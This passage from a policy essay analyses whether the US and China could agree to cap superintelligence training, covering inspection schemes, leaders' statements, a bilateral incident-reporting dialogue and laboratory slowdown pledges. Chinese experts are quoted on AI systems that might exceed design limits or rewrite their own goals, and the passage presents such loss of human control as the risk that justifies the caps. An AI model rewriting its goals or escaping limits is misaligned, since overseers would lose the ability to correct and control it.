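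AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet be using its product. They recommend that governments keep these training clusters separate from the chips that run military AI, so that inspections do not reveal military secrets. They concede that inspections would become harder if developers learned to train across many sites or with far fewer chips.

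This argument weakens as a plan's cap gets lower. To enforce MIRI's limit, inspectors would have to inspect many ordinary commercial data centres, while Aguirre's higher cap would require less intrusion. MIRI can answer that a state afraid of extinction would accept more exposure, as Katzke and Futerman also expect.

### Whether both governments see the danger alike

Neither government currently talks as though it faces the risks described in *The Manhattan Trap*. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed watching.

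The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these measures would cap training. Some members of Congress want much stricter limits, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for an urgent pause and a ban on ASI.

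The Chinese government sounds more cautious about safety but no more eager for a halt. President Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But when American executives called for a slowdown in September, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that China would continue the open and inclusive development of AI for everyone's benefit, the Russian technology site iXBT reported.

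Chinese experts were more explicit at a Hong Kong forum, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount" and would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a government-linked AI strategy institute, described AI as a human-built engineering system, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He thought evidence and market forces should set the pace of development.

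Gao's exception matters because a system that rewrites its own goals is close to what MIRI fears. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. A Chinese government that took this warning seriously might accept a cap on training as a precaution. The panel apparently agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, which is much the same as the intelligence recursion described earlier, but disagreed with the Americans about whether to slow down.

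Mistrust makes the problem worse. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the state-run newspaper Global Times thought that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused both aimed to contain China. Analysts in another Global Times article, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), described the American executives' appeal as a commercial strategy to protect their market position. On the American side, Bessent argued that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both p and q in the formula above are therefore probably low. Even a government that put the risk at 15% and gave its rival an even chance of halting would race, because 15% × 50% is only 7.5%.

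Katzke and Futerman could reply that governments that don't believe ASI would give them a decisive military advantage have no reason to race to it either. They distinguish such a race from an ordinary effort to stay ahead in technology. But companies can build ASI without their governments deciding to pursue it, and a government that sees only ordinary competition has little reason to stop them. The Trump administration also calls AI in general "super intelligence", which blurs the line between ASI and other AI that a treaty limited to ASI would depend on.

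The argument therefore works better as a prediction about two alarmed governments than as a description of the present ones. It also suggests that an accident that frightened both at once would do more to change their minds than evidence that alarmed only one, because the alarmed government would still expect its rival to race.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have at least begun to talk. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired a first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026, according to udn. At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing exchange about risks and benefits, which the White House called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue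 was due to meet again by November.

According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would let the United States and China warn each other quickly about a serious incident. The two countries would also compare ways of testing advanced models before release. These measures resemble the first steps in MIRI's plan, but nothing Bessent listed would itself limit training.

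Nine days later the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the talks, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Washington had tightened its rules on rented chips days before the meeting.

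udn reported that the two sides had set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. In December, Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month.

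At the Hong Kong forum, Gong suggested a practical next step: the two governments would agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report. The agreement would be modest, but it would test trust with little risk, since each side could see whether the other reported an embarrassing failure. A government that hid an accident would be a poor candidate for a treaty that relied on it to declare its chips.

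### What the laboratories would do about countries that carry on

Some AI companies have been more willing than their governments to discuss a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him. Amodei set out three steps: outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Only the third directly concerns countries that would not slow down.

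According to Free Press Journal, Amodei and Altman have since said that their companies slowed internal development, at what Altman called a real competitive cost. Amodei also proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But he opposes a full pause, partly because he fears authoritarian rivals, which implies that the slowdown he supports would last only as long as the American lead.

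Slowing down would use up the American lead more gradually than stopping. If American companies moved at half their usual speed and Chinese companies continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. At three-quarters speed it would last 28 months. Stricter chip controls could extend both periods, and the American companies could use the time to work on safety. Before the lead ran out, the United States would have to speed up again or persuade China to slow down too.
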